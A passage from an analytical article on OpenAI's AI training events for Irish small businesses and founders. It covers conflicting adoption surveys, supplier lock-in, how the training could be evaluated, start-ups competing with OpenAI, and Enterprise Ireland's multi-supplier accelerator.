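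At the other extreme, 89 per cent of SME leaders in OpenAI's survey of 200 people already used AI tools at work, and 63 per cent of the firms used ChatGPT, according to Irish Tech News' *Almost 9 in 10 Irish SME leaders now using AI*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found that 65 per cent of Irish companies used AI, the highest rate in Europe, according to Goron in *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption but struggles to turn use into*. A European Central Bank study of 12 euro area countries also found high use, but it put Ireland near the bottom at below 65 per cent, while the Netherlands, Finland and Austria were all above 80. Ireland's first place deserves some suspicion because AWS, unlike the central bank, sells AI services.

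Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the question asked. An owner who drafts emails in ChatGPT will tell a pollster that they use AI, but may not report it to the statistics office as a technology the firm has adopted. A Small Firms Association survey supports this reading. Fewer than one in five small firms had built AI into their business models, close to the CSO's figure, and the association saw a "significant gap" between basic and strategic use, according to The Irish Times' *Fewer than one in five small firms have built AI into their* (2026).

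Most owners have tried AI, but perhaps only one firm in six has made it part of how the business runs. The full day in March was a fairly good way to help firms move from trying AI to using it regularly, because each was supposed to leave with something it could use again the following week. A one-hour introduction is poorly suited to that. The government's skills advisers are also worried about the gap between large and small firms, and warned of a two-speed economy in a report covered by The Irish Times in *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace of neighbouring* (2026).

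OpenAI's training has been tiny compared with the rate at which Irish firms are already adopting AI. AWS estimated that more than 160 Irish businesses adopted AI for the first time every day over the past year. Even if the true number is half that, the March event reached only about as many firms as adopt AI in a day or two without it.

### Skills or customers

The programmes teach useful skills as well as how to use OpenAI's products. Some of the skills the firms learned in Dublin work with any supplier's model, including describing a task precisely, giving the relevant facts and testing the answers. But the exercises used only ChatGPT, and the firms saved much of their work there. A florist who later prefers Google's Gemini can copy the instructions across but has to set up and test the assistant again, which many won't bother to do.

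This is ordinary commercial behaviour. Google's course ends with three months of extended access to Google AI Pro, its paid service. OpenAI doesn't always have to provide the training itself, either. Local Enterprise Office Limerick's *ChatGPT Work* advertises a three-hour online course on OpenAI's product. The office is a public body that supports small businesses.

Small firms would bring OpenAI little direct revenue. If all 20,000 firms in the six countries bought one ChatGPT subscription at the €300 a year assumed earlier, OpenAI would receive €6 million a year, compared with its annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Goodwill may be worth more to OpenAI, because a company that wants light regulation and government customers benefits when ministers open its events and praise it in its press releases.

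Founders are a better commercial prospect for OpenAI than small firms. A florist may never need more than a few subscriptions, but a start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's API pays more as its sales grow. One success among the 150 could bring in more than all the small firms combined. The October announcement mentions no training in other companies' models, although a founder choosing a supplier would benefit from comparing several.

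### Does the training work?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of any of the Irish programmes. OpenAI has released results only for earlier events, its Small Business AI Jams. MENA Startup Digest reported that 78 per cent of participants built a working AI workflow in one day and 42 per cent saved more than five hours a week using AI.

The first result shows that the teaching was competent, since the aim of the day was to build a workflow. The second is weak evidence that the training saved anyone time. In OpenAI's Irish survey, leaders who used AI said it saved them an average of 5.3 hours a week, and most had presumably never been to an OpenAI event. People who sign up for AI training are also likely to be keener on AI than other owners.

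A fair evaluation would use randomly chosen participants. OpenAI asks firms to apply, so if there are more applicants than places, it could draw lots and compare the firms that got a place with those that didn't. Six and twelve months later, an outside researcher could ask both groups how long a few routine tasks take, how many mistakes reach customers, and what they spend on AI. The researcher could also find out whether the firms can do the same work with another supplier's model, to separate general skill from familiarity with ChatGPT.

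Counting how many firms use AI would not be enough to judge the programmes. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank study found no statistically significant difference in productivity between users and non-users overall, although technology firms that used AI were more likely to report higher productivity. Only 7 per cent of firms called their use significant, so the overall result may be a poor guide to what thorough adoption could achieve. An event with 120 firms is also too small to detect a modest effect on sales, so OpenAI would need to pool results from several cities on its European tour.

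### Start-ups that compete with their supplier

Founders who build on OpenAI's models run the risk that OpenAI may start selling the same thing. Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, works with OpenAI. In 2026 OpenAI launched its own legal product, Astra for Law.

Tricia Troth, who heads OpenAI's commercial work with start-ups in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, answered a question about this at the company's developer day in London. Tech.eu reported that she said OpenAI was there "to be the catalyst for most of these startups", acknowledged "tension" with some of them, and said the company responded by working closely with them. She gave the example of Legora, which had developed a legal plug-in with OpenAI.

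This argument has some merit. OpenAI earns money when start-ups use its models, so it would lose revenue if it drove them all out of business or to Anthropic and Google. It also cannot build a good product for every profession. But Legora is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose the example and already has reason to keep such an established company as a customer. A founder with a prototype and no customers has much less bargaining power.

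The supplier also has an advantage on price. In an invented example, a start-up charges lawyers €100 a month and pays OpenAI €40 of that for the model, which costs OpenAI €20 to run. If OpenAI sells a rival tool for €50, it has €30 left for its other costs. The start-up could match that price, but it would have only €10 left. Competition between model suppliers should limit what OpenAI can charge if the start-up can switch.

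Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy in India, gave founders a blunter answer in May. She argued that those who dread OpenAI's next update are probably building the wrong product, and that a lasting business needs deep intellectual property, expertise in its field or data that nobody else has, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Strategy Head in India Reveals Codex Writes 80% of Company’s Code* (2026). Her answer is more useful to a founder than the word "catalyst", because she concedes that OpenAI will not hold back. Her advice is also hard to follow, since a new company rarely has unique data, and the quick prototypes that the Founder Cafe is meant to encourage are the easiest products to copy.

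### The state's accelerator

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the state agency Enterprise Ireland launched an AI accelerator in which founders can deal with several suppliers. Dogpatch Labs, OpenAI's partner in the Founder Cafe, will run it. Kitson (2026) reported in *Enterprise Ireland announces new start-up accelerator at AI Summit* that the accelerator is the first specialist course in a €21 million national accelerator programme.

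The accelerator will take ten companies for 12 weeks and will not ask for shares in them. It has more than 30 partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, according to ThinkBusiness' *AI accelerator to scale up Irish start-ups*. Eligible companies can get technology and cloud credits that could exceed €1 million in total, or about €100,000 each if all ten shared them equally. Suppliers give credits away for the same reason that OpenAI trains founders, but here they must compete for the same ten companies.

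This looks like the better offer for a founder who can get in, because it has a stated length and public backing and isn't tied to a single supplier. But it has only one place for every 15 in the Founder Cafe, so most founders will not have the choice. The AI Ecosystem Accelerator at University College Dublin, funded by the European Commission and national governments, is a smaller public alternative. Twenty start-ups have completed it, according to ThinkBusiness' *10 AI-first start-ups chosen for UCD accelerator*.

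Founders could also combine the programmes, using the Founder Cafe to build a prototype quickly and then testing it on other companies' models before committing to OpenAI's. Dogpatch Labs works on both programmes, so it is well placed to arrange this, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have announced a link between the two programmes.
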